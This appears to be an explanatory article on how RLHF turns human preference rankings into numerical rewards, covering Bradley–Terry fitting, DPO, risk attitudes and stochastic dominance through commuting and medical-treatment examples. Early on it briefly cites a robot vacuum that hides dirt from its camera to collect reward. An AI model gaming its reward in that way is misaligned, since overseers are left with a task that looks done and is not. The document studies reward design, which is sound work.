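# Turning human preference orders into a numerical reward, and the bias this can add

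## What does a preference order say, and what does a reward function add?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Designers used to write the rule behind these numbers by hand. Since about 2011, researchers have also shown people pairs of behaviours, asked which is better, and fitted a numerical rule to many such answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011, and lists later uses in robotics, games, image generation and the fine-tuning of large language models. Older papers call this approach preference-based reinforcement learning, but the usual name today is reinforcement learning from human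 feedback, or RLHF.

The person supplies a ranking, but the agent trains on numbers, which contain more information than a ranking does. The agent acts on this added information even though nobody stated it.

### Why researchers turned to comparisons

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes four problems with hand-written rewards. An agent may collect the reward without doing the task, as when a robot vacuum cleaner covers up dirt so that its camera can't see it. A reward often has to guide the learner towards the goal as well as define the goal, and experimenters find it hard to balance the two. Some events should be avoided no matter what, but standard algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so in a cancer-treatment task somebody has to pick an arbitrary finite penalty for the patient's death. When a task has several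 aims, the designer needs to know how much of one to trade for another, which may be unknown.

Comparisons seemed to avoid the problem of choosing reward values. Wirth and colleagues describe them as feedback "not subject to arbitrary reward choices". They are also easier to give. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert observes that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

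The claim about arbitrariness is true of the feedback, but not of the reward that an algorithm then fits to it. The agent in the cancer task still needs a number for the patient's death, and that number now comes from the fitting procedure instead of the designer.

### A drive to work

Suppose an agent drives a person to work each morning and can take either the motorway or a back road. The motorway takes 25 minutes when it is clear and 75 when it jams. The back road always takes 40.

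A trajectory is the record of the states the car passed through and the actions the agent took during one morning's run, and a segment is any continuous part of a trajectory. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. "Always take the motorway" is a policy, and because traffic varies by chance, it produces a clear run on some days and a jammed one on others. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, stresses that "lottery" is a technical term for any risky option whose probabilities the chooser knows, or finds it suitable to act as if she knew. If the motorway jams one day in four, the motorway policy is a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the clear run and a 1/4 chance of the jam.

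The person watches three recordings and ranks them: clear motorway first, back road second, jammed motorway last. That ranking is a preference order. A reward function, by contrast, gives a number to each step. Adding up the numbers along a trajectory gives its return. Averaging the returns of all the trajectories a policy can produce, each weighted by its probability, gives the policy's expected return:

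expected return of a policy = Σ (probability of trajectory under the policy) × (return of trajectory)

Training pushes this quantity as high as it will go.

Training an agent from a ranking takes two stages, which in practice alternate. First, the algorithm picks pairs of trajectories or segments, asks a person which they prefer in each pair, and fits a reward model, which is a reward function chosen to agree with the answers as well as possible. Fitting it requires a preference model, an assumed formula that links the hidden rewards to the person's answers. This is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of its return minus the other's. Then an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on the reward model's output, and the new policy's runs supply new pairs to ask about.

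Kaufmann and colleagues note that in most preference learning, the fitted function is used to compare more items, as it was fitted to do. Here it is used to train an agent instead, and they warn that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies.

### Two reward functions, one ranking

If the clear run has a return of 10, the back road 9 and the jam 0, the numbers agree with the person's ranking, and so would 10, 5 and 0. In general, if a set of returns fits a ranking, so does any increasing relabelling of them, meaning any change that keeps lower numbers strictly below higher ones. The only information that all these relabellings preserve is ordinal, meaning which option is better. An agent that only has to choose among sure outcomes needs nothing more, because it picks the option with the highest return, and that option is the same under every relabelling.

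Both reward functions fit every comparison the person made, but they lead to different choices of road because one of the options is a lottery. The motorway is jammed one day in four, so its expected return is 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 0 = 7.5. The car therefore takes the back road when that road is worth 9, and the motorway when the back road is worth 5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the same demonstration with bare numbers. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order, but the second average becomes 5. Averages of purely ordinal numbers are meaningless because changing the numbers while keeping their order can reverse which average is higher.

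Only one family of relabellings is safe for lotteries: multiply every return by the same positive number and add the same constant, so that u becomes a·u + b with a > 0. The average of a·u + b is simply a times the average of u, plus b, so whichever lottery had the higher average keeps it. Any relabelling that stretches some gaps more than others will reverse the ranking of some pair of lotteries. (The constant must be the same for each whole trajectory. An extra point per step would reward long drives.)

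Scaling and shifting a reward function preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. In the example, the back road's reward is nine tenths of the way up from the jam's to the clear motorway's in the first reward function, and halfway up in the second. That position is cardinal information, which the ranking does not contain.

A standard way to measure the gaps between a person's ranked options is to offer her gambles. Frank Ramsey proposed this in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took it up in the 1940s. For example, we can offer a driver a choice between the back road for certain and a gamble between the clear motorway and the jam, and vary the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens when the chance of a clear motorway is 3/4, the back road sits three quarters of the way up the scale from the jam to the clear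 motorway. If it happens at 9/10, the back road sits nine tenths of the way up.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The procedure assumes that a person values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when this assumption is justified. Their theorem sets four conditions on a person's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries.

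- The preferences are complete: for any two lotteries, the person ranks one above the other or is indifferent. Stefánsson finds this plausible where the options are much alike, as pension plans are, and less so where they are as different as curing cancer and eradicating poverty.
- They are transitive. Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
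- They are independent of common parts. If the person prefers the back road to the motorway, she still prefers it on learning that, whichever she picks, there is the same one-in-ten chance that the car will not start.
- There are no infinite gaps. Whenever B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people feel that no chance of winning £10 could justify a risk to their life, but, as Stefánsson notes, the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note.

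If the preferences meet all four conditions, and only then, there is a way of assigning numbers to the outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. The numbers are unique except for a positive scaling and a shift. (A patient's death that must be avoided "at any cost" would breach the fourth condition, which is why no finite penalty ever captures it.)

Lambert calls the theorem "the result RLHF leans on to justify fitting a scalar reward", though he doubts that real preferences meet its four conditions. A separate problem arises even for a person who meets all four. The theorem takes preferences over lotteries as its input, but someone who watches two recorded drives and picks one has ranked two certain outcomes rather than two gambles.

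Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, state the theorem for reinforcement learning in terms of preferences between probability distributions over trajectories, and remark that existing guarantees for preference-based learning start by assuming an underlying reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) likewise counts a reward function as expressing a person's preferences only if it ranks lotteries over trajectories as she does.

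In other work, the step from a preference order to a numerical reward is easy to miss. Wirth and colleagues describe a common approach in which the fitted utility only has to give the preferred trajectory of each pair the higher number. The policy is then chosen to maximise the expected value of that utility. They cite von Neumann and Morgenstern for the claim that a scalar utility always exists if no two trajectories are incomparable. One does exist for a finite set of options with transitive preferences, but it is only ordinal. Changing its numbers while keeping their order can therefore reverse which of two policies has the higher expected utility.

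Lotteries are the typical way to get cardinal numbers from preferences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1936 construction that does without them. Noise in people's answers also matters. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examined the common assumption that people compare segments by their partial return, the sum of the rewards within each. They proved that under this assumption, even unlimited noiseless comparisons are not guaranteed to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies. Anything a reward model learns about the size of reward gaps from comparisons of sure outcomes comes largely from the pattern of people's inconsistencies, interpreted through an assumed formula.

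### Four kinds of added information

Most obviously, a reward function adds the sizes of the gaps between options. The person said that she prefers a clear motorway to the back road and the back road to a jam, but not whether the first preference is stronger than the second. The reward function gives each option a number, and the differences between those numbers imply an answer.

The spacing of the numbers also determines the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the fitted return equals minus the number of minutes on the road. The motorway takes 37.5 minutes on average and the back road takes 40, so the agent takes the motorway every day. A person with a meeting at nine might well prefer the certain 40. An agent that maximises expected return has no separate setting for caution, so any caution has to come from the spacing, here from placing the jam much further down than its 75 minutes suggest.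 In von Neumann and Morgenstern's scheme, the same question about gambles determines both the spacing and the attitude to risk, so the two always match. Numbers from any other source are not guaranteed to match the person's attitude to risk. For example, a person who rates the three drives 10, 7 and 0 out of ten has not said that she would judge a gamble between them by its average rating.

The third addition is the division of credit among steps. People judge a stretch of behaviour as a whole, but the reward model assigns a number to each step, so the credit for that judgement has to be divided among the steps. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Even perfect answers about lotteries would not settle it, because in Colaço Carr and colleagues' version of the theorem, the preferences determine the total reward for each trajectory, and many different step rewards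 add up to the same totals.

Some of this freedom is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that leave various results intact. One such change, potential shaping, assigns a number to every state. At each step, it adds the new state's number to the reward and subtracts the previous state's number (ignoring discounting). Over a complete run, these numbers cancel except for the starting state's, which no action can change, so the best policies stay the best.

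Other ways of dividing a drive's reward among its steps do change the agent's behaviour. If every clear drive in the recordings happened to cross a new bridge, the fit may assign reward to crossing the bridge, and the agent may later go out of its way to cross it. Treating a drive's worth as a sum of separate step rewards is also an assumption. A person who doesn't mind one wrong turn but is furious at the second does not judge by adding up steps, unless the description of each state includes the wrong turns already made. Wirth and colleagues warn that splitting such a judgement into immediate rewards is error-prone.

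Finally, a reward function ranks pairs of trajectories that nobody compared. Wirth and colleagues list this among the advantages of fitting a utility function, since the algorithm can evaluate new trajectories without going back to the person. Without it, the method would need too many human comparisons to be practical. Some of these rankings follow from the person's answers. If she prefers the clear motorway to the back road and the back road to the jam, transitivity implies that she prefers the clear motorway to the jam. Many other rankings do not follow from her answers. Suppose she has compared the clear motorway with the back road and, on another day, a punctual train with a late one. Six different rankings of the four journeys agree with her two answers. The reward model puts all four on a single scale, and the agent uses that scale to decide whether to drop her at the station.

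## How does an algorithm turn comparisons into numbers?

To fit a reward function to comparisons, an algorithm needs a way to measure how well the function's rewards match people's choices. Most current methods base this measure on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss

Call the difference between two options' returns, R(A) − R(B), the gap between them. The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap into a probability:

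P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

A gap of zero gives a probability of 1/2. As the gap widens, the probability climbs towards 1 but never reaches it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call this formula the binary logit model. The Elo system in chess uses a very similar formula to predict how often one player will beat another from the difference in their ratings.

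Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, drew the chess analogy when they applied the formula to deep neural networks. They had contractors watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. For each pair the contractor picked a winner, called a tie, or answered that the two were impossible to compare. A network gave every step of every clip a reward, and training adjusted the network until the totals predicted the answers as well as possible. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

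loss = −Σ ln P(the option the person chose beats the other)

If the current rewards give the person's choice a probability of 0.9, that comparison adds 0.11 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds 0.69 and at 0.1 it adds 2.30, so confident wrong predictions add the most. A tie counts as half a win for each clip. Christiano and colleagues left incomparable pairs out of the data, but the network still computes a total reward for each clip in those pairs, and so ranks them.

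### How disagreement becomes strength

Suppose people compare A with B a hundred times and A wins 75. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.75, and the formula gives that probability only when the gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. In general:

gap = ln(win rate / (1 − win rate))

If A wins 99 times instead, the gap is about 4.60, roughly four times as large. Nobody said that A was four times further ahead; the figure comes entirely from how rarely the answers conflicted. If A wins every time, the gap is infinite, because any finite gap predicts an occasional loss for A, so widening it always improves the fit.

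Most pairs of clips get only one answer, which isn't enough to measure a win rate for the pair. The network in effect pools answers about clips that it processes in similar ways, so how much disagreement it finds depends partly on which clips it treats as alike.

The gaps also depend on the formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people can make mistakes however large the difference is. Wirth and colleagues list another method that replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. The table applies each assumption to the same win rates, with the normal curve rescaled to match Bradley–Terry at 75%.

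| Win rate | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry with 10% random answers | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.09 |
| 99% | 4.60 | infinite | 3.79 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Multiplying a whole column by a constant would be harmless, but no constant turns one column into the other. The gap at 99% is 4.2 times the gap at 75% under Bradley–Terry and 3.4 times under the normal curve.

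### Fitting three outcomes

The infinite gap is a practical problem because people give many unanimous answers. Suppose a person always says that healthy is better than unchanged and that unchanged is better than dead, and let h, u and d be the rewards for these three medical outcomes. The Bradley–Terry loss on its own has no minimum, because when h > u > d, doubling all three rewards always lowers it.

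A standard remedy is to add a penalty on large numbers. The fit then minimises

−ln P(healthy beats unchanged) − ln P(unchanged beats dead) + λ(h² + u² + d²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution follows from symmetry. Replace h with −d, u with −u, and d with −h. The two gaps change places and the squares stay the same, so the whole expression keeps its value. It has only one minimum, which must therefore be unchanged by the swap. That requires u = −u, so u is zero, and h = −d. With λ = 0.1 the rewards are 1.18, 0 and −1.18. With λ = 0.01 they are 2.82, 0 and −2.82. A weaker penalty stretches the scale, but "unchanged" stays exactly halfway.

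Rewards of 1, 0 and −1,000 fit the person's answers just as well. The equal spacing comes from the penalty, and it would make an agent indifferent between leaving a patient unchanged and taking a gamble with equal chances of cure and death.

The spacing also depends on how often the person answers each question. Suppose she compares healthy with unchanged ten times and unchanged with dead once, always giving the same answer to each question. With λ = 0.1, the gap between healthy and unchanged becomes 3.04, and the gap between unchanged and dead becomes 0.80. Death is now a small step down, although her preferences have stayed the same.

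Stopping training early also keeps the numbers finite. If all three rewards start at zero and move in small steps down the slope of the loss, symmetry again keeps the gaps equal. In a real network, the penalty applies to the weights instead of directly to the rewards, and outcomes share those weights, so the gaps may not be equal, but their sizes still don't come from the person. Christiano and colleagues used a squared penalty of this kind and set its strength by how well the network predicted comparisons held back from training. This tests the predicted answers but not the spacing between rewards.

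### The older margin loss

Earlier methods often used a loss from ranking algorithms, which Wirth and colleagues set beside the logistic one:

loss for one comparison = max(0, 1 − gap)

The loss falls to zero once the preferred option's reward is 1 higher than the other's, and a wider gap doesn't lower it further. Unanimous answers therefore cause no trouble. But the required gap is 1 for every comparison, whether the choice is between two routes to work or between life and death. In the medical example, any rewards that make both gaps at least 1 fit perfectly. A light penalty on large rewards then selects the smallest that fit, 1, 0 and −1, so the two gaps are equal again.

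The margin loss also discards the win rate. If A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the total loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1, and the same is true for 51 wins or 99. This kind of method does not treat noise as strength of preference, but it has no other information about strength, so it uses a constant gap. Wirth and colleagues describe a related method that fits numbers to positions in a ranking, so that neighbours are always one unit apart, and they call its scale "somewhat arbitrary".

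### Pairs that nobody compared

Once every option has a number, the Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two options' numbers to predict how often one beats the other. Adding differences multiplies the odds. If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C at the same rate, the model gives A odds of 9 to 1 over C, a 90% win rate, though nobody has compared A with C.

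Sometimes no chain of comparisons links two options, as with the commuter's roads and trains. If the algorithm stores one number per journey and uses the squared penalty, and the two roads are compared as often as the two trains, the numbers in each pair settle at equal distances above and below zero. The clear motorway then ties exactly with the punctual train. A network would probably break the tie using features the journeys share, such as length. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two factors that determine how much data a fit needs, namely how connected the comparisons are and how lopsided the preferences are.

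*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) describes a further effect of lopsided preferences. In its example, option i beats k in 99% of comparisons, and k beats j in only 2%. The data include no comparisons of i with j. Two training runs reproduce the 2% exactly, but one learns 99.99% for i over k and the other 98.01%.

For i against j, the second run predicts a 50% win rate. The paper reports 96% for the first run, but its own formula gives 99.5%. With either figure, a difference of two percentage points on a pair in the data becomes a difference of nearly fifty on a pair outside it. This happens because the prediction for an unseen pair depends on the rewards, and when a win rate is near 100%, even a large difference in reward changes it very little. A win rate of 98.01% corresponds to a reward gap of 3.90, and one of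 99.99% to a gap of 9.21.

Xu and Kankanhalli found the same pattern in a reward model released by the chip maker Nvidia. In their example, a user asks how to poison somebody, and the assistant replies by asking why the user wants to know. The model preferred this reply to a harmful one with probability 0.9993. Adding a sentence in which the assistant hesitates to answer lowered that to 0.9820. Against a different harmful reply, the same addition lowered the probability from 0.9526 to 0.4378, so the model now favoured the harmful reply. Under the formula, the first drop implies the second. The example also shows that adding a harmless sentence can move a real reward model's scores by more than three units.

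They also counted how often such near-certainty occurs in 8,552 pairs of replies from a test set published by the AI company Anthropic. Nvidia's model assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to the reply people had chosen in 1,795 pairs, about a fifth. A smaller reward model from the OpenAssistant project did so in 167 pairs. Both counts used the same human choices, so the difference in apparent strength of preference comes from the models and their training.

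### Dividing a score among steps

For a trajectory, R(A) is a sum of step rewards, and the loss contains only the sum. A single comparison therefore raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount and lowers the reward of every step in the other clip. The steps end up with different rewards because they also appear in other clips.

Suppose a person compares two drives of two steps each and prefers "bridge, then clear road" to "junction, then jam". If the algorithm fits one reward per step and penalizes the square of each reward, it splits the gap between the drives' total rewards equally among the four steps. The bridge and the clear road each get plus a quarter of the gap, and the junction and the jam each get minus a quarter.

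In a second answer, she prefers "junction, then clear road" to "bridge, then jam". The bridge and the junction have now each appeared once on the winning side and once on the losing side, so their rewards become zero. The clear road gets all the credit and the jam gets all the blame. The fit produces this sensible division only because the recordings happened to separate the bridge from the traffic.

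Christiano and colleagues added up the steps without discounting later ones. They note that this assumes the person is indifferent to when things happen within a clip, which may be reasonable for a two-second clip.

Wirth and colleagues describe two ways to avoid dividing a trajectory's score among its steps. The first scores the whole trajectory from summary features, but this rules out the standard algorithms that learn from step rewards. The second asks people which of two states has the better long-run prospects, which leaves them to work out the credit. Wirth and colleagues also report a method that assumes every step contributed equally. It needs fewer comparisons, but the assumption is false for many tasks.

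### Direct preference optimisation

Some methods have no separate reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers hardly used this direct approach for a long time, and that interest revived with the fine-tuning of language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known example, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The derivation of DPO shows where the added numbers remain when the reward model is removed.

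Ordinary RLHF for a language model maximises the reward of the responses, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Let β be the strength of that penalty. The policy that solves this problem has a known form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to a prompt, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, r(y) is the reward, and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

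r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference between their rewards is then β times the difference between their log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjust the policy directly. They describe the procedure as "equivalent to fitting a reparametrized Bradley-Terry model".

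A 75% win rate still means a gap of ln 3, but the gap now describes the policy. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the log-ratios must differ by 10 × ln 3. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other, relative to the reference model, by 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. If the answers are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as this factor grows without limit. The penalty β doesn't prevent this because it only sets the scale for converting between gaps and log-ratios. A two-stage method can at least keep the reward finite first and then hold the policy near the reference model.

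DPO settles uncompared pairs in the same way. Xu and Kankanhalli used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In one dataset, dogs beat cats 99% of the time, the rate at which cats beat birds varied from 0 to 100% in five-point steps, and no example compared dogs with birds. They measured each trained model's preference by querying it 200 times. Across the six orderings of the animals, learned preferences shifted from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. When they replaced the 99% with 50%, the learned preferences changed more gradually. The theory fits these results only loosely. Some of the large shifts fell outside the regions where it predicts them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

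### When noise does measure strength

A serious defence of this approach is that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the rate of mistakes can reveal how close they are. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses this idea in a procedure with a proven guarantee. People compare a trajectory many times with one fixed reference trajectory, and the algorithm averages their answers and inverts the preference formula to get a reward. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then find a nearly optimal policy with no more experience of the environment than it would need if it saw the true rewards.

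The guarantee holds only if the algorithm is given the curve linking reward gaps to win rates, and if that curve is never flat over the range of rewards in question. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine even with only two candidates. The same is true when answers contain no noise, because the curve is then a step.

The curve also has to describe how the person errs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry corresponds to the case where random noise with a logistic distribution is added to the gap. That is an assumption about psychology, and some choices break it. Almost anyone offered £11 or £10 will take the £11 every time, so the formula would give an enormous gap. It would give a tiny gap between two careers if the same person wavered between them for weeks. In both cases the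 answers measure how easy the options are to tell apart rather than how much the choice matters.

Pooling answers from different people causes another failure. If 75 people firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B, the fit returns a gap of 1.10, the same as for one person who picks A 75% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that two-way comparisons cannot recover the mix of preferences in such a group, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

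Even when the curve has the right shape, its steepness may be wrong. Many models multiply the reward gap by a rationality coefficient, which represents how consistent the person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that researchers often set it to 1 without measuring it. For one person with constant noise, this only rescales the rewards. But when some kinds of question are harder than others, using a single coefficient makes the estimated gaps too small for the harder ones. Ghosal and colleagues measured the coefficient by asking people to answer according to reward functions that the experimenters already knew. In simulations, assuming too much consistency did more harm than assuming too little.

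The comparisons allow a partial check of whether a Bradley–Terry model is suitable. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model can reproduce a set of win rates only if each option can be given a positive strength such that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two strengths. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 90% of the time. Suppose A actually beats C only 75% of the time. The algorithm then fits the closest Bradley–Terry model, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. With equal weights, A beats B 68% of the time in the fitted model. If A and C are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs, A beats B only 64% of the time in the fitted model, even though the win rates in the data are the same.

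Passing the check doesn't show that the gaps measure strength of preference. Suppose a developer has a strong language model write all the winning replies and a weak one write all the losing replies, independently of each other. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fits such data exactly. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's, which doesn't depend on how strongly anyone prefers the reply.

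## When do the added numbers change what the agent does?

A fitted reward contains gaps whose sizes nobody stated. Wrong sizes affect the agent's behaviour only when it chooses between options with uncertain outcomes, and even then only for some choices.

### A treatment that cures nine patients in ten

Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, illustrate the problem with a medical treatment. The patient ends up healthy, unchanged or dead, in that order of preference. Suppose the treatment cures with probability 0.9 and kills with probability 0.1, and a patient who goes without it stays unchanged. Give healthy a reward of 1, unchanged 0 and dead −d, where d is any positive number. Then

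expected reward of treating = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−d) = 0.9 − 0.1d

expected reward of not treating = 0

The agent treats the patient if d is below 9 and refuses if d is above 9. Every positive d is consistent with the ranking, so the ranking alone does not determine whether this patient gets the treatment.

Fixing the first two rewards at 1 and 0 loses no generality, because scaling and shifting can put any reward for three ranked outcomes in this form. The penalty d is therefore the reward gap between unchanged and dead divided by the gap between healthy and unchanged. If a treatment cures with probability p and otherwise kills, the agent gives it whenever d is below p/(1 − p), the odds of a cure. Joppen and Fürnkranz describe this trade-off as the number of patients who have to recover for each one who may die.

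The same formula gives the agent's medical policy for each fit from the previous section. With equal gaps, d = 1, so the agent would give a treatment that cures 51 patients in 100 and kills the other 49. When the person compared healthy with unchanged ten times and unchanged with dead once, the gaps were 3.04 and 0.80. That makes d about 0.26, so the agent would give a treatment that cures 21 patients in 100 and kills the other 79.

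A wrong d often does no damage. Suppose a patient's attitude to risk corresponds to d = 19, while the agent's reward has d = 4. She would accept a treatment only if the chance of a cure were above 95%, while the agent gives it whenever the chance is above 80%. They disagree only about treatments with a chance between 80% and 95%. If every treatment the hospital offers cures 97% of patients, the error doesn't change what the agent does.

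The numbers can also make an agent too timid. Joppen and Fürnkranz describe a platform game in which a character must jump over deadly gaps to progress. Monte Carlo tree search, a popular planning algorithm, simulates moves and averages the rewards that follow each one. A few deaths pull down the average for jumping, so the agent often stands still, which other researchers have called cowardly behaviour. How often this happens depends on how far the designer sets the reward for dying below the reward for standing still.

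### The penalty for death in a simulated cancer trial

Researchers who write rewards by hand have to choose d themselves. In 2009 the biostatisticians Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng proposed a clinical trial design that uses reinforcement learning to find the best treatment for each patient at each stage. They tried it on 1,000 simulated cancer patients, each given six monthly doses of chemotherapy. A higher dose killed more of the tumour but was more toxic, and both toxicity and tumour size raised the risk of death. Each month's reward had one part for survival, one for the patient's wellness and one for tumour size. Death subtracted 60 points and a cure added 15.

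They justified the 60 by noting that most phase III trials, the large late-stage ones, take overall survival as their main measure. That is a reason for a large penalty, but not for 60 in particular. If only death and cure counted, 60 against 15 would mean d = 4. The treatment in the example above would be worth 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 60 = 7.5 points, and the agent would give it. A penalty of 150 is also large, and it would make the same treatment worth −1.5 points. (In the simulation itself, the monthly points for wellness and tumour size shift these thresholds.)

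Wirth and colleagues used this cancer task as their example of an arbitrary finite penalty. An infinite penalty for death fails because chemotherapy always carries some risk of death. Every dosing policy would have an expected return of minus infinity, so the algorithm could not rank a careful policy above a reckless one. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) argue more generally in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* that in many domains numerical feedback is not readily available, or people define it arbitrarily to suit conventional algorithms.

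The figure of 60 is arbitrary, but it is visible, so a doctor can work out that it means accepting one death for four cures, and object. In a fitted reward, d may come from the strength of a penalty on large numbers and from how often each question came up, and nobody has to justify its value.

### Choices that the spacing cannot change

Some choices between lotteries are the same under every reward that respects the ranking. Let u₁ > u₂ > … > uₙ be the rewards of the outcomes, from best to worst, and let Pₖ and Qₖ be the probabilities that lotteries A and B, respectively, give one of the k best outcomes. A stochastically dominates B if Pₖ ≥ Qₖ for every k, with Pₖ > Qₖ for at least one.

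The proof that every such reward prefers A is short. An outcome's reward equals the worst reward plus all the gaps between that outcome and the bottom. The gap between outcome k and outcome k + 1 counts whenever the lottery gives one of the k best outcomes, which happens with probability Pₖ. Therefore

expected reward of A = uₙ + Σ Pₖ × (uₖ − uₖ₊₁)

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. Subtracting the same expression for B gives

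expected reward of A − expected reward of B = Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ) × (uₖ − uₖ₊₁)

Every gap uₖ − uₖ₊₁ is positive because the reward follows the ranking. If A dominates B, no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so the agent chooses A whatever the sizes of the gaps.

If A is ahead for one k and behind for another, A has the higher expected reward when the gap at the first k is large enough, and B does when the gap at the second is large enough. So the gap sizes can change the choice exactly when the lotteries differ and neither dominates the other.

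*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) proves this result for policies, treating each policy as a lottery over trajectories. It also gives an example of two policies where neither dominates the other, and lowering the worst return from 0 to −2 reverses their order.

In the medical case, treating raises the chance of being healthy from 0 to 0.9 but lowers the chance of staying alive from 1 to 0.9. Neither option dominates, so the choice depends on the value of d. A second treatment that cured 90% of patients, left 5% unchanged and killed 5% would dominate the first, so it would have a higher expected value under any reward that respects the ranking.

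Sure outcomes are the simplest case of dominance, since the better of two certain outcomes always dominates the other. Lotteries over only two outcomes are equally safe, because there is only one place to draw the line. This limits a remark about games by Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, an earlier version of their paper. They observe that programmers who score a win as 1 and a loss as −1 often change the loss to −0.5 to encourage learning, and that a learner's behaviour may change as a result. If a draw counts as 0, the best policy can indeed change. Offered a certain draw, the agent gambles on a win when its chance is above 50% under the first scoring and above 33% under the second. In a game without draws, both scorings have the same best policy, because a higher average then simply means a higher chance of winning. (This assumes no discounting. With discounting,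 the agent can gain by putting off a loss.)

A simulated trial in the 2021 paper has a mixture of safe and sensitive choices. Joppen and Fürnkranz gave the agent four options, scored on a scale of wellbeing from 0 for death to 1:

- a treatment that gives 80% of patients full wellbeing and kills 20%
- a treatment that gives 20% full wellbeing and kills 80%
- no treatment, which leaves every patient at 0.6
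- a mild treatment, which brings every patient to 0.7

The 80% treatment dominates the 20% one, and the mild treatment dominates no treatment, so any reward that respects the ranking rules out the 20% treatment and no treatment. The choice between the other two depends on the numbers. With death at 0, the 80% treatment averages 0.8 and beats the mild one, but with death at −0.6 it averages 0.68 and loses. Joppen and Fürnkranz ran a standard algorithm that looks for the option with the highest average reward, with death at 0 and 500 patients per run. About 80 of the 500 patients died at the setting that produced the most wellbeing.

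In longer tasks, dominance is hard to achieve. A policy that raises the chance of the worst outcome by one in a million cannot dominate, however much better its other results are. Dominance can also be hard to check. Drago and colleagues' test for a complete ranking goes through the list of trajectories once, but that list can grow exponentially with the length of the task. When the person has left some pairs unranked, one policy has to dominate under every complete ranking that fits the answers. In the commuter example, that means all six rankings of the four journeys. Drago and colleagues know of no efficient way to check this and conjecture that the problem is computationally hard.

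### Changes of reward that leave the best policy alone

An agent usually has many more than two policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave the set of best policies unchanged.

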